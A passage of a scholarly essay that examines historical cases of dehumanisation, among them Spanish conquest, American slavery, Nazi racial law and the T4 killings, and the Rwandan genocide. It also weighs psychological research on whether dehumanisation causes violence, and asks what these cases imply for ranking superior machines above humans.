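Slavery was ordinary in Greece when Aristotle argued in *Politics* that it could be right. Critics held that only law separated slaves from free people and that slavery was therefore unjust. Aristotle replied that some people are slaves by nature. In his account, a natural slave can follow reason in someone else but doesn't possess it himself, and he stands to his master as the body stands to the soul, or a tame animal to a man. Aristotle concluded that such a person is better off with a master.

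Aristotle admitted that natural slaves are hard to identify. He wrote that nature aims to give them strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that the opposite often happens. He also granted that his critics were partly right, since an army may capture people who do not deserve slavery, and a master who relies only on law and force has no common interest with his slave. Many of the enslavements around him would have been unjust under a strict reading of his theory. Greeks avoided that conclusion by reserving the word "slave" for foreigners.

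Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, like the self-moving statues of legend, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He also wrote that if some men's bodies differed from other men's as much as the statues of the gods do, everyone would agree that the inferior should be slaves of the superior. By Aristotle's reasoning, a machine that worked unaided would remove one reason for people to keep slaves, but if it also plainly surpassed us, that would be an argument for making us its slaves.

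Spain applied the theory in the Americas. According to Columbia College's *The New World*, the Pope granted Spain a protectorate in 1493, apologists were citing Aristotle to justify slavery by 1512, and the humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who translated the *Politics*, wrote the most strident statement of the case in 1544. His book, *Democrates Alter*, is a dialogue in which Democrates speaks for Sepúlveda and a German called Leopold raises objections. Democrates argues that anyone slow to understand is a slave by nature, and that if such people refuse to obey, their betters may justly make war on them. He calls the indigenous peoples half-men and says they differ from the Spanish as apes do from men.

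Democrates denies that the cities, trade and elected kings of the Mexica (Aztecs) count against his view. He says that necessity drives any creature with some reason to build houses, and that spiders also make things no human can copy. He even counts the elected kings against the Mexica. He argues that a people who could have chosen freedom when a king died, and didn't, must have been born to serve. By this reasoning, no achievement could have raised their rank.

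Leopold's best objection concerns hereditary monarchy, Spain's own form of government. Prudently using Tunis as his example, he asks whether a kingdom should pass to a wise younger brother instead of a foolish heir, if the wisest should rule. Democrates agrees in principle, but says that the upheaval would do more harm than the bad king. So Sepúlveda thought superior wisdom justified a war of conquest abroad but not a change of monarch at home, and applied the principle only where it gave his own side power.

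The emperor Charles V had scruples about the conquests. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, he halted them in April 1550 and summoned a panel to Valladolid to hear both sides. Sepúlveda spoke for three hours on 15 August. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had spent nearly fifty years in the Americas, replied for five days. According to EHNE, a digital encyclopedia of European history, the panel included eminent theologians and members of the royal councils and had to decide whether such a war could be just.

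According to History on Trial's *New Spain*, Las Casas denied that the indigenous peoples were barbarous and attacked the authority of Sepúlveda's sources. He even defended human sacrifice as a sign of religious feeling, since it offered God the most valuable thing people had. Much of his case, however, used Aristotle's criteria, which he reinterpreted to show that the people of the Americas were fully rational and so not natural slaves. This answered Sepúlveda well, because Sepúlveda had his facts wrong, but it doesn't show what Las Casas could have said about a people who really were less rational than their conquerors.

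The panel met again in 1551, and at least one judge had still not given his opinion six years later. The conquests continued, and in 1573 Philip II banned the word "conquest" and recommended "pacification". War and disease killed millions, according to an introduction to Las Casas's *In Defense of the Indians*, and colonists forced many of the survivors to work for them. Disease spread regardless of doctrine, so the death toll doesn't measure the effect of Sepúlveda's ideas. The dates are also evidence against blaming those ideas for much of the harm. Spaniards had been seizing land and labour for about twenty years before anyone is known to have cited Aristotle to justify it, and Spain's New Laws of 1542 had already declared indigenous people free by the time Sepúlveda wrote.

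### Slavery before race in the United States

In Virginia too, exploitation came first. The historian Barbara Fields (1990), in *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America*, points out that the tobacco boom of the 1620s depended mainly on English indentured servants, who owed their masters years of labour. Masters sold them, bet them at cards, and beat or killed them without being punished. An African slave for life then cost twice as much as an English servant for five years, and would probably die within five years.

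From the 1660s, planters had more reason to buy Africans, because people were living longer and fewer servants were coming. Freed servants had also become dangerous to the rich, and in 1676 they joined slaves and servants in burning the colony's capital. Planters who bought Africans got labourers for life who could not claim the rights of Englishmen. Fields attributes these rights to centuries of struggle between the English lower classes and their rulers. Africans' own struggles had taken place elsewhere and gave them no protection in an English colony.

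The laws in American Social History Project's *Colonial Virginia Laws on Slavery and Servitude (1639-1705)* show the assembly establishing the lower rank of slaves one rule at a time. From 1662 a child was slave or free according to the mother's condition, so a planter who fathered a child by a woman he owned also owned the child. From 1667 baptism no longer offered any hope of freedom. In 1669 the assembly decided that a master who killed a resisting slave while punishing him had committed no felony, reasoning that nobody would maliciously destroy his own property. The members thus expected the owner's financial interest to protect slaves' lives in place of a legal right.

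Fields believes that the doctrine of racial inferiority took even longer to develop than slavery did. She dates it to the American Revolution, when slaveholders began to declare that all men had a natural right to liberty. Anyone who believed that and still kept slaves needed to find something in the slaves' nature that excluded them from that right. Earlier societies had relied on vaguer ideas because they had never claimed that people were equal. If she is right, the belief in equal human worth was one of the reasons people needed this form of dehumanisation.

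Other historians, including Winthrop Jordan in *White over Black* (1968), give more weight to English prejudice against Africans from the start. Virginia did exclude black people from its 1639 rule that everyone must have arms, more than twenty years before the date Fields gives for systematic special treatment. But this exclusion is much less than a theory of natural inferiority, and colonists did not need such a theory to begin buying people.

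In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live on free soil. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that black Americans could not be citizens. In a passage reproduced in House Divided's *Dred Scott Case (1857)*, he wrote that for more than a century white people had regarded them as so inferior that they had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". Taney was describing past opinion, but he used it to decide what the Constitution allowed in his own day, and so inferred people's legal rights from their low social standing. Justice John McLean replied in his dissent that several states, including slave states, had recognised black men as citizens by letting them vote.

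Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the new Confederacy, made the doctrine official in a speech of March 1861. He said of the Black man that "slavery, subordination to the superior race, is his natural and moral condition", and that no earlier government had been based on this principle. He acknowledged that the doctrine was recent, although slavery in Virginia was by then two centuries old. Jefferson and most of the founders, he said, had thought slavery violated the laws of nature, and many of his listeners could remember when his own view was not generally accepted. He compared the doctrine to the discoveries of Galileo and Harvey, which had also met resistance.

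The 1860 US census counted 3,953,696 enslaved people, almost a third of the population of the slave states, according to a University of Maryland table. Slaveholders wanted them to produce cotton and tobacco and had little reason to kill them in large numbers, but the trade that supplied the Americas with captives was deadly. According to estimates from SlaveVoyages, a database of Atlantic crossings, 12.5 million people were taken from Africa and 10.7 million disembarked, mostly in Brazil and the Caribbean. The difference of about 1.8 million is a rough measure of the deaths at sea.

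### Nazi racial law

The Nazis, unlike the Spanish and the planters, had a doctrine that ranked people before they had power. Their party programme of February 1920 reserved citizenship for people of German blood and stated that no Jew could belong to the nation. German Jews had been legally equal since 1871. In April 1933 the new government dismissed most Jewish civil servants, and on 15 September 1935 it passed the Nuremberg Laws, which took away Jews' citizenship and banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans.

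The government then had to define who was a Jew. A decree of November 1935 classified people by their grandparents' religion, although officials claimed to be classifying them by blood. It counted anyone with three or more Jewish grandparents as a Jew, and it treated a grandparent as Jewish if he or she had belonged to a Jewish religious community.

According to the philosopher Johannes Steizinger, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, some Nazi thinkers used two concepts of humanity to deal with the obvious fact that Jews were human. They held that Jews were human in a biological sense but not in a metaphysical one, because they lacked the "race-soul" that supposedly enables a people to create a culture. The SS pamphlet *Der Untermensch* ("The Subhuman") of 1942 gives a cruder version of this idea, describing a creature with hands, feet, eyes and a sort of brain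 that looks like a human being but is spiritually lower than any animal. No observation could count against this claim either, since its writers had already conceded every visible likeness.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the number of Jews murdered at six million, and estimates that the Germans also killed around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war and at least 250,000 Roma. Mass shootings of Jews in the Soviet Union began in the summer of 1941, so the killing was well under way when the pamphlet appeared. The racial laws, however, came years before the killing, so the Nazi case fits the argument in steps better than slavery does, at least in the order of events. Historians still disagree about how much the beliefs and the propaganda contributed to the killing.

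Nazi propagandists presented Jews as inferior, but also as cunning and immensely powerful, secretly controlling both Moscow and Wall Street. The psychologist Susan Fiske argues that people who seem competent but cold are envied and dehumanised as machine-like. Groups can therefore be in danger when others believe they are too capable, as the Tutsi later were in Rwanda.

### The killing of disabled people

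Under the racial laws, rank depended on descent, and nothing a person did could change it. Another Nazi programme ranked people largely by what they could do. Its intellectual origins go back to 1920, thirteen years before Hitler took office. That year the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, neither of them a Nazi official, published a short book arguing for permission to destroy "life unworthy of life". Hoche described some patients as mentally dead and as a burden the nation could not afford.

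From January 1934 German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under a law against hereditary disease. In October 1939 Hitler signed a note, backdated to the first day of the war, authorising doctors to give incurable patients a "mercy death". His government never published a law permitting the killings. An office in Berlin, later known as T4 after its address at Tiergartenstrasse 4, sent questionnaires to asylums asking about each patient's diagnosis, length of stay, race and capacity for work. Three medical assessors then each marked a copy of the form with a red plus for death or a blue minus for life, usually without seeing the patient.

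Staff at six killing centres gassed 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941, according to T4's own count. Historians put the total killed at around 250,000, including children, patients in occupied countries, and those whom doctors and nurses starved or poisoned after the gassings officially stopped. Maike Rotzoll, Gerrit Hohendorf and colleagues studied a large sample of the surviving patient files and found that the ability to do useful work mattered most in deciding who lived. But from 1940 T4 killed Jewish patients as a group because of their descent, however well they could work.

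A T4 statistician calculated that the deaths of 70,273 patients would save the state more than 880 million marks over ten years. Colonial Virginia had treated the death of a slave as a financial loss, and compensated the owners of slaves killed under the law of 1705. Both systems placed people at the bottom, but T4's officials thought they had a reason to kill them, whereas those who profited from slaves had a reason to keep them alive.

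Of the five cases, this one is closest to the fear that people will measure human worth by ability and find that machines have more of it. Most of the T4 victims were ethnic Germans, whom the regime considered the highest race, but their rank did not protect them once officials applied a different standard. In a sermon in Münster on 3 August 1941, Bishop Clemens August von Galen warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could also kill old people, worn-out workers, and soldiers who came home crippled. Hitler halted the gassing of patients three weeks later, but the killing continued less openly.

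The T4 questionnaire makes it much easier to take seriously Vallor's complaint about measuring intelligence by economically valuable work. But T4 set a minimum below which life supposedly had no value, and it didn't need any being at the top of the scale to do so. An artificial superior would raise the top of the scale without necessarily raising the minimum. People would be in danger for the same reason only if someone also raised the minimum. Someone could do that, perhaps by comparing ordinary workers with machines as Hoche compared patients with healthy workers.

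The case also exposes a weakness in the threshold views that seemed to protect people from supra-personal beings. Some of the people murdered in the T4 program had very little capacity for practical reasoning, so a defender of thresholds needs another reason why killing them was wrong. Persico's view that dignity is unearned protects them too, if one accepts the religious or other premise it rests on.

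### Rwanda

In Rwanda, European colonisers ranked Tutsi above Hutu and kept themselves above both. Hutu and Tutsi shared a language and a religion and lived on the same hills, and before colonial rule a family could move from one category to the other as it gained or lost wealth. The categories were still unequal. A largely Tutsi elite ran the royal court, and Catharine Newbury shows in *The Cohesion of Oppression* (1988) that in the late nineteenth century chiefs began demanding a form of forced labour from Hutu alone, which hardened the division before Europeans had any control.

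Europeans then attributed the inequality to race. The explorer John Hanning Speke proposed in 1863 that the region's rulers descended from a superior people from Ethiopia. Belgian officials, who took over Rwanda from Germany in 1916, accepted a version of this story and acted on it by replacing Hutu chiefs with Tutsi and reserving most higher schooling for the sons of Tutsi chiefs. Gérard Prunier reports in *The Rwanda Crisis* (1995) that by 1959 Tutsi held 43 of the 45 posts for chiefs and 549 of the 559 for subchiefs. The Belgians used these chiefs to collect taxes and exact forced labour at little expense. Most Tutsi held no office and were hardly better off than their Hutu neighbours.

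In the early 1930s the Belgian administration in Rwanda counted the population and issued identity cards naming each person's group. About 15 per cent registered as Tutsi, 84 per cent as Hutu and 1 per cent as Twa. Families had previously been able to change groups, but now children officially inherited their father's group.

Belgium changed sides in the late 1950s, after educated Tutsi began to demand independence. When Hutu activists rose in November 1959, the Belgian commander, Guy Logiest, backed them and replaced many Tutsi chiefs with Hutu. Hundreds of people died in the first violence, and well over 100,000 Tutsi fled during the next few years. The independent republic kept the identity cards. In their 1957 manifesto, Hutu leaders had opposed removing the ethnic entry from the cards, because without it nobody could have proved how many of the good jobs went to Tutsi.

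The old story that the Tutsi were a superior race of conquerors from Ethiopia also lasted, but it could now be used to cast them as foreign invaders. In a speech in November 1992, the politician Léon Mugesera spoke of sending the Tutsi back to Ethiopia by way of a river, and in 1994 killers threw thousands of bodies into the rivers. The historian Alison Des Forges estimated in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999) that soldiers, militias and ordinary citizens murdered at least half a million people between April and July of that year, including about three-quarters of the Tutsi in Rwanda. The United Nations has used a figure of 800,000, and the Rwandan government counts more than a million. In its 1998 judgment against the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu, the first conviction for genocide by an international court, the Rwanda tribunal described how men at roadblocks checked identity cards and killed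 those whose cards read "Tutsi".

The sequence is more complicated than in the other cases. Inequality existed before the racial doctrine, which made it more rigid. Sixty years after the cards appeared, people who rejected the old ranking used the same categories to kill those it had favoured. The civil war, which Tutsi exiles began by invading from Uganda in 1990, also contributed to the killing. The exiles' army defeated the government in July 1994 and has dominated Rwandan politics ever since, so the fall of the Tutsi was not permanent. Neither their fall nor their return to power followed from their official superiority.

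Colonial Rwanda shows that a group can hold high rank without secure power. Belgian administrators ranked Tutsi as natural rulers for as long as it helped them govern, and they could dismiss the Tutsi who held office under them. An artificial superior might likewise hold a high rank that a company or government had given it and could take back. In that situation, concern about domination should start with whoever assigns the rank. Elevating one group can also endanger its members, including those who never gained anything from it, as happened in Rwanda.

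### How far the comparison reaches

Sepúlveda, Stephens and the Nazis all ranked their own people highest and stood to gain from it. People who rank machines above humans are ranking themselves lower, and they have no such motive unless they own or control the machines. The familiar comparison with Nazi racism therefore applies best to a machine that declares itself superior, or to owners who claim authority through it. The Belgian administration is a better comparison for people who rank something other than themselves highest.

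A more serious limit is that both ranks were human in every case. The claim of natural superiority was false, and people could have discovered this by talking to those they ranked below themselves. But a machine might really be better at reasoning than people are. None of the five cases had a ruler whose mind was far superior to the minds of everyone he ruled, so we cannot learn from them how such a ruler would behave, or how people would treat each other under one.

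In these cases, whether the claim of superiority was true made little practical difference. Sepúlveda explained away the cities of Mexico, and the Nazis used baptismal and synagogue records to identify members of a supposed race. Fields mentions Russian nobles who sincerely believed that serfs had black bones, although they must have had many chances to see those bones. Even a true claim of superiority wouldn't have justified these regimes. Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, wrote of black people's abilities in an 1809 letter that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of anyone's person or property. This is a stronger defence than the one Las Casas relied on, because it would still hold against a being that really was cleverer than we are.

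These five cases are also weaker evidence of a general pattern than five independent ones would be, because they borrowed ideas and personnel from one another. Sepúlveda took his theory from Aristotle. Fields notes that the English reused their reasons for suppressing the Irish, almost word for word, against Africans and American Indians. The Nazis took the word *Untermensch* partly from a translation of the American writer Lothrop Stoddard, and James Whitman shows in *Hitler's American Model* (2017) that Nazi lawyers studied American bans on interracial marriage. T4 staff later ran the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

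People remember these cases because they ended so badly. Testing whether ranking people leads to mass killing also requires looking at societies that ranked people and did not go on to kill them in large numbers. Nepal had one of the most detailed legal hierarchies anywhere. Its code of 1854 sorted the whole population into castes, from those who wore the sacred thread down to untouchables, and set different punishments for the same crime according to the caste of the offender and the victim. The hierarchy remained in law until 1963, and no government in that period tried to exterminate the people at the bottom. Russian nobles believed for centuries that they were naturally superior to their serfs. The state put down peasant revolts brutally, but it never set out to destroy the serfs as a class, and Alexander II freed them in 1861.

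People of higher legal rank dominated those below them in both societies, as step 4 predicts. The Nepalese code named castes whose members could be enslaved, and slavery there remained legal until the 1920s. Russian landlords could sell serfs, flog them and send them to Siberia. Legal rank accompanied domination whether or not a society carried out mass killing, though the people who wrote the ranks into law were usually already in charge.

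## Whether dehumanising beliefs cause violence

If the people who write ranks into law are usually already in charge, other people's low rank may do little to explain how they gained power. Finding low standing and domination together doesn't establish Step 4, the claim that low standing makes people easier to dominate. Slaveholders might have called Africans subhuman merely to excuse what they were doing for money. In that case, lowering people's standing, with machines or otherwise, would not put them in anyone's power.

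Most of the research on this question concerns violence, which is narrower than domination. Studies of attitudes to violence can help establish whether people who think less of others are more willing to kill, exploit, punish or neglect them once they have the power to do so, but not how they got that power, such as how a master came to own his slaves.

### Smith's account

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025) argues in *Real Dehumanization* that perpetrators often do think of their victims as less than human, and that this makes violence easier. By "less than human" he means having less intrinsic value than a human being. Someone can believe this about victims and still think they are extraordinarily strong or cunning, as the Nazis did with Jews.

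Social species need inhibitions against violence within their communities. Smith argues that humans extend these inhibitions to outsiders, so we find it hard to kill. Cultures have suppressed these inhibitions with intoxicants, rituals, religious ideologies and weapons that kill from a distance, and he thinks dehumanisation is another method. People accept dehumanising ideas because they defer to experts even against the evidence of their senses. When a physicist tells Smith that his chair consists of tiny particles in empty space, he believes it, although the chair looks solid. In the same way, people who trust a preacher or a race scientist can come to believe that their neighbours only look human.

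People who are told by an expert that others are subhuman still see them as human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith suggests that Heinrich Himmler devised the gas chambers partly to spare camp guards face-to-face encounters that might have revived their inhibitions. If so, years of propaganda had not been enough to make killing easy for the guards.

### The paradox of dehumanisation

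The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom doubt that dehumanisation explains much cruelty. Manne argues that only a human being can be a rival, a traitor or a usurper, and she thinks misogynists see women as threatening in ways that only humans can be. The Nazis subjected Jews to humiliating punishments, and lynch mobs claimed to be bringing guilty men to justice, but people don't try to humiliate rats or hold them responsible for crimes. Smith calls this the paradox of dehumanisation, because perpetrators in the cases that seem clearest treat their victims as having traits that only humans have.

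The clergyman Morgan Godwyn raised this objection in 1680. He asked why slaveholders who claimed that Africans were brutes made some of them overseers of the rest, since nobody puts cattle in charge of a business. The philosopher Stanley Cavell similarly argued that a slaveholder might go to great lengths to convert his slaves, or to keep Christianity from them, but does neither with his horses. If the sceptics are right, people commit much of their worst violence because they think the victims are dangerous or guilty, and the victims' perceived low standing matters less than step 4 assumes.

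Smith answers that perpetrators believe their victims are both human and subhuman. He quotes a woman named Maria, who took part in a 1993 pogrom in the Romanian village of Hadareni, where a mob murdered three Roma men. She told a reporter that "Gypsies are not really people", then called them criminals, and then vermin. Sceptics treat "vermin" as an insult, which makes her remarks consistent. Smith agrees with Freud that human minds are often inconsistent, and thinks she meant all of it. He thinks the contradiction also helps to explain the cruelty. He compares it to a werewolf, which is horrifying because it is both wolf and man, while a wolf may only be dangerous. People who see their victims as both human and subhuman, he argues, feel a similar horror. He concludes that people who seem to regard others as nothing more than animals are probably not dehumanising them.

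A theory on which perpetrators believe two opposite things is hard to refute, since almost anything they say will fit one belief or the other. Smith tries to address this with testimony that is hard to read as figurative. Wilhelm Bayer directed a children's hospital in Hamburg that took part in the Nazi killing of disabled children. When prosecutors charged him with crimes against humanity after the war, he replied that such a crime can only be committed against people, and that his patients had not been human beings. Bayer had an obvious motive for saying so. Werner Catel, another paediatrician in the programme, was still advocating such killings in the 1960s, when he told *Der Spiegel* that the children would never become human. Smith also cites Elie Ngarambe, a participant in the Rwandan genocide, who told an interviewer that the killers had not known the Tutsi were human beings. When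 Alexander Landry and colleagues (2025) asked people who had described a group as subhuman whether they meant it literally, Smith reports, a significant proportion said they did.

This is good evidence that some people hold the belief, but much weaker evidence that the belief caused any killing, because Bayer, Catel and Ngarambe all spoke after the killings and could have adopted it to live with what they had done. The doctors' cases are still important because nobody regarded their victims as rivals or traitors, so Manne's objection hardly applies. The children they killed also resemble the people whom a ranking by ability would endanger more closely than any enemy group does.

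### True humans and ideal humans

Perpetrators can regard their victims as both human and not human without contradiction if "human" has more than one meaning. In *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, Ben Phillips describes an experiment in which participants read about Jim, an evil member of our species, and Xanthon, a kind and generous alien. They tended to agree that Jim was biologically human but "not a true human after all", and that Xanthon was a true human but not a biological one. Phillips distinguishes *descriptive* dehumanisation, which is denying that someone is fully human in the biological sense, from *normative* dehumanisation, which is denying that someone has the deep commitment to good values that people expect of a true human. Nazis who accepted that Jews were biologically human could still have believed that they were evil and therefore not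 true humans. The belief that Jews were evil would also have given these Nazis a motive for humiliating and punishing them.

Bloom objected that this stretches the word too far. The ideal person would not be evil, so on this view any serious moral criticism would count as dehumanisation. Phillips replied by testing whether people mean "ideal" when they say "true". He told 204 participants about Michael, who has never done anything wrong, and William, who tries to be good but sometimes lies or cheats. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated Michael higher as an ideal human (76 to 56) but William higher as a true human (84 to 65). Apparently, people can think someone falls short of the ideal without thinking him less human.

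In another study, 112 participants rated twelve groups, ranging from firefighters to serial killers, and said how much they wanted to attack or avoid a typical member. The less truly human they thought a group was, the more they wanted to do both, even after Phillips controlled for how warmly they felt towards it. True humanness and warmth predicted the wish to attack about equally strongly (standardised coefficients of −0.25 and −0.24), but warmth predicted the wish to avoid more than twice as strongly as true humanness did (−0.38 against −0.17). The results are relevant to persecution and exclusion, but they are correlations between opinions, and wanting to attack someone could equally lead people to deny that person's humanity.

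A machine that outperforms people gives nobody a reason to think people are evil. Somebody would have to persuade the public that human beings were morally bad deep down before an artificial superior could provoke normative dehumanisation. Even a morally perfect machine might not make people seem less human by comparison. Participants thought William was more human than the flawless Michael, and Phillips suggests they imagined Michael being good in an unemotional, robotic way.

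### Ratings of humanity, and Over's objections

Nour Kteily and colleagues measured dehumanisation more directly in *The Ascent of Man* (2015). They showed participants the familiar drawing of an ape turning by stages into an upright human, and asked them to place social groups along it on a scale from 0 to 100. Psychologists call this *blatant* dehumanisation because any participant can see what the question is about. In seven studies across three countries, low ratings of a group predicted hostile attitudes towards it, even after accounting for ordinary prejudice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these attitudes included support for vengeance and for bombing soldiers and civilians indiscriminately.

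Blatant dehumanisation also rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombing and the murder of a soldier in Woolwich, London, both in 2013. Results from the scale are therefore relevant mainly to war and revenge. The timing also suggests that violence can cause dehumanisation, whether or not dehumanisation causes violence.

The ratings don't always reflect a belief that a group is less than human. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, researchers asked American participants to explain their answers. Some said they had misunderstood the drawing or made a mistake. Others thought that illegal immigrants deserved to suffer. Roughly as Manne would predict, these participants rated immigrants as *more* human than did those who simply disliked immigrants or thought them less than human.

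The psychologist Harriet Over goes further in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), questioning whether seeing people as less human explains harm to them at all. Propagandists call their victims criminals and traitors, which only humans can be, and she thinks that propagandists who call their victims rats usually mean that the victims are disgusting or dangerous people. She and her colleagues also criticise the subtler measures, in which researchers infer dehumanisation from the traits or emotions that participants assign to a group. In their experiments, participants assigned pleasant traits to their own group and unpleasant ones to outsiders, regardless of whether the traits were uniquely human. For example, most people consider jealousy uniquely human, but they readily attribute it to outsiders.

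Two later papers apply the same idea to harm. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* finds what its title states. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* attributes the effect of calling people animals to how unpleasant it makes them seem. Research on children also gives different results for different measures. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* (2025) links dehumanisation with bullying, while *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* reports no sign of subtler forms of dehumanisation in how children judge gender-nonconforming peers.

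Over's critics can reply that Kteily's scale predicts hostility even after accounting for prejudice, and Phillips's measure does so even after accounting for dislike, so neither measures only how unpleasant people find a group. Smith can accept much of what Over says about the subtler measures, because he also considers them inadequate. The finding that many people mean "subhuman" literally also counts against the view that the word is nearly always a metaphor.

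Machines might make people look less rational and less refined, and Over's criticism is strongest against the measures of dehumanisation based on those traits. If a lack of reason or refinement affects punishment only when it makes someone seem nasty, then looking slow beside a machine should not make anyone a target. Her criticism is weaker against blatant dehumanisation, but for machines to cause that, people would have to conclude that humans had become less evolved, and a machine's arrival doesn't obviously suggest that.

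### Violence for gain and righteous violence

Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) thought that both sides might be right about different kinds of violence. In *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence*, they call violence *instrumental* when people use it to get something else, as when scientists hurt animals in medical research, and *moral* when people think the victim deserves it.

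Five studies tested whether dehumanising victims makes people more willing to harm them. In surveys, participants who saw victims as less able to think and feel were more likely to support sweatshop labour, experiments on animals, and drone strikes that kill civilians as a side effect. These views did not predict support for the death penalty or for drone strikes on terrorists. In experiments with imagined scenarios, dehumanising descriptions made participants more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to harm him for behaving immorally. An intuitive explanation is that sympathy discourages people from profiting from another person's suffering, and it weakens if that person doesn't seem to feel much. Someone who wants revenge, however, needs a victim who can suffer and understand why.

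Other evidence fits the first half of this. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports that participants who came to see animals as more capable of feeling were less inclined to use violence against them for gain, although some of the overall effects could not be distinguished from zero. The philosopher Edouard Machery, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, notes that nineteenth-century defenders of slavery often claimed that slaves were relatively insensitive to pain. That claim would have been useful to people who profited from slavery.

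The second half is less well supported. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, participants who dehumanised criminals recommended longer and harsher sentences and thought them less suitable for rehabilitation, regardless of how outraged they were or how much they disliked the offender. Punishing criminals is a clear case of moral violence, so dehumanisation does seem to accompany some moral violence.

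The disagreement may come from what researchers measured. Rai and colleagues measured the denial of mind, while Phillips measured the denial of good character. Thinking that someone feels little plausibly makes it easier to use them, and thinking that they are wicked plausibly makes people want to hurt them. Researchers who call both beliefs "dehumanisation" will keep getting conflicting results.

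If machines lowered people's standing, either by being placed above people or by resembling them, they would probably do so by leading people to deny that others have minds. Rai's results suggest that this would make exploitation easier to accept. However, his participants only expressed attitudes or imagined choices, and none of them made money from real harm.

### Propaganda and killing

Because questionnaires can't reproduce a genocide, some researchers have studied records of real ones. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) counted words for mental states in Nazi propaganda about Jews. They used 140 items from an archive of English translations, about 57,000 words in total, published between November 1927 and April 1945. They separated words for *experience*, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", from words for *agency*, such as "plan" and "think", and dated the start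 of the Holocaust to July 1941.

Before that date, experience words became steadily rarer in passages about Jews, while agency words stayed about as common. Once the mass killing had begun, agency words became more common. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists first denied that Jews could feel, which would weaken readers' moral concern, and later presented them as scheming demons. Both results could support Smith's theory, and the second could also support Manne's.

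The evidence for the first trend is thin. A decline that size would appear by chance about three times in a hundred if nothing had changed (p = 0.032). Only 58 of the 210 months contained enough text to analyse, and more than four-fifths of the months before the killing began are missing. The analysis also concerns the people who wrote propaganda, and can't establish what their readers believed or did. The denial of feeling came before the killing, which suggests a link with extermination but doesn't show that one caused the other.

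*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) isolates a cause much better. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM called on Hutu listeners to exterminate the Tutsi. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, more or less at random, so the study could compare villages that differed mainly in whether people could hear the station. It measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in each village. In total, about 77,000 were prosecuted for organised militia violence and 432,000 for violence by individuals.

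Participation was 12 to 13 per cent higher where RTLM reception was one standard deviation better. Another station, which didn't broadcast calls for genocide, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 10 per cent of all participation, or about 51,000 perpetrators. Its broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into the militias where people could hear them, and another 16,000 through reception in neighbouring villages, probably because local leaders who had listened went out recruiting.

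Critics have doubted the estimate because it uses being within range of a station as a substitute for listening to it, which is questionable given what is known about Rwandans' listening habits. Adding radio reception to the model also doesn't improve its predictions for places outside the data used to fit it. The political scientist Scott Straus argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, in which case the same words might have done little in a country at peace. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* pointed out that an estimate of the radio's average effect can't disprove his argument.

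Even if the 10 per cent estimate is right, it covers the effect of all the station's broadcasts, and dehumanising language was only part of them. Announcers often called Tutsi cockroaches, but their most common inflammatory statements presented them as human enemies. These were reports of atrocities by the Tutsi-led rebels, and allegations that local Tutsi were conspiring with the rebels or that the rebels wanted power over the Hutu. RTLM also made it clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and interviews with killers suggest that many of them wanted the loot. The study can't show how far listeners joined in because they despised the Tutsi, because they feared them, or because they had learned that they could kill and steal without punishment.

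Other scholars think dehumanisation often grows as the killing goes on. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Aliza Luft for the view that participants in genocide may begin by seeing their victims as fully human and change their minds as they get used to violence. Jonathan Leader Maynard accepts that dehumanisation can help people to kill but thinks scholars exaggerate its role in mass killing. He observes that British and American policymakers in the Second World War held the Germans in contempt but rarely denied that they were human, even as the Allies bombed German cities.

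The evidence on mass killing supports a modest version of step 4. Dehumanising ideas probably make killing easier for some people, but fear, orders and the promise of impunity can also lead people who don't hold such ideas to kill.

### Exploitation and neglect

Step 4 is more plausible for harms that don't require hatred. If denying people's minds mainly makes it easier to profit from harming them, those whose standing falls are more likely to be overworked, underpaid or experimented on than hunted down. They may also get less help, since people are less inclined to help those they dehumanise, according to evidence cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia. However, some psychologists argue that thinking of a patient as a mechanical system can free a doctor to solve the medical problem and reduce burnout, so a reduced view of someone's humanity doesn't always lead to worse treatment.

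*A Metaphysics of Dehumanization* (Killmister 2023) describes neglect in homes and hospitals for the elderly. An intern at a hospital in South Carolina told a colleague to think of a patient with advanced dementia as a plant and of himself as the gardener who had to water her. In Australia, a public inquiry found that care homes routinely restrained residents with straps or drugs. One resident, who had waited hours for help with basic needs such as going to the toilet, told the inquiry that the neglect made them feel like a carcass in an abattoir. Few of the people responsible can have believed that the old were subhuman. A journalist who described nursing-home staff giving residents demeaning nicknames thought the staff meant no disrespect.

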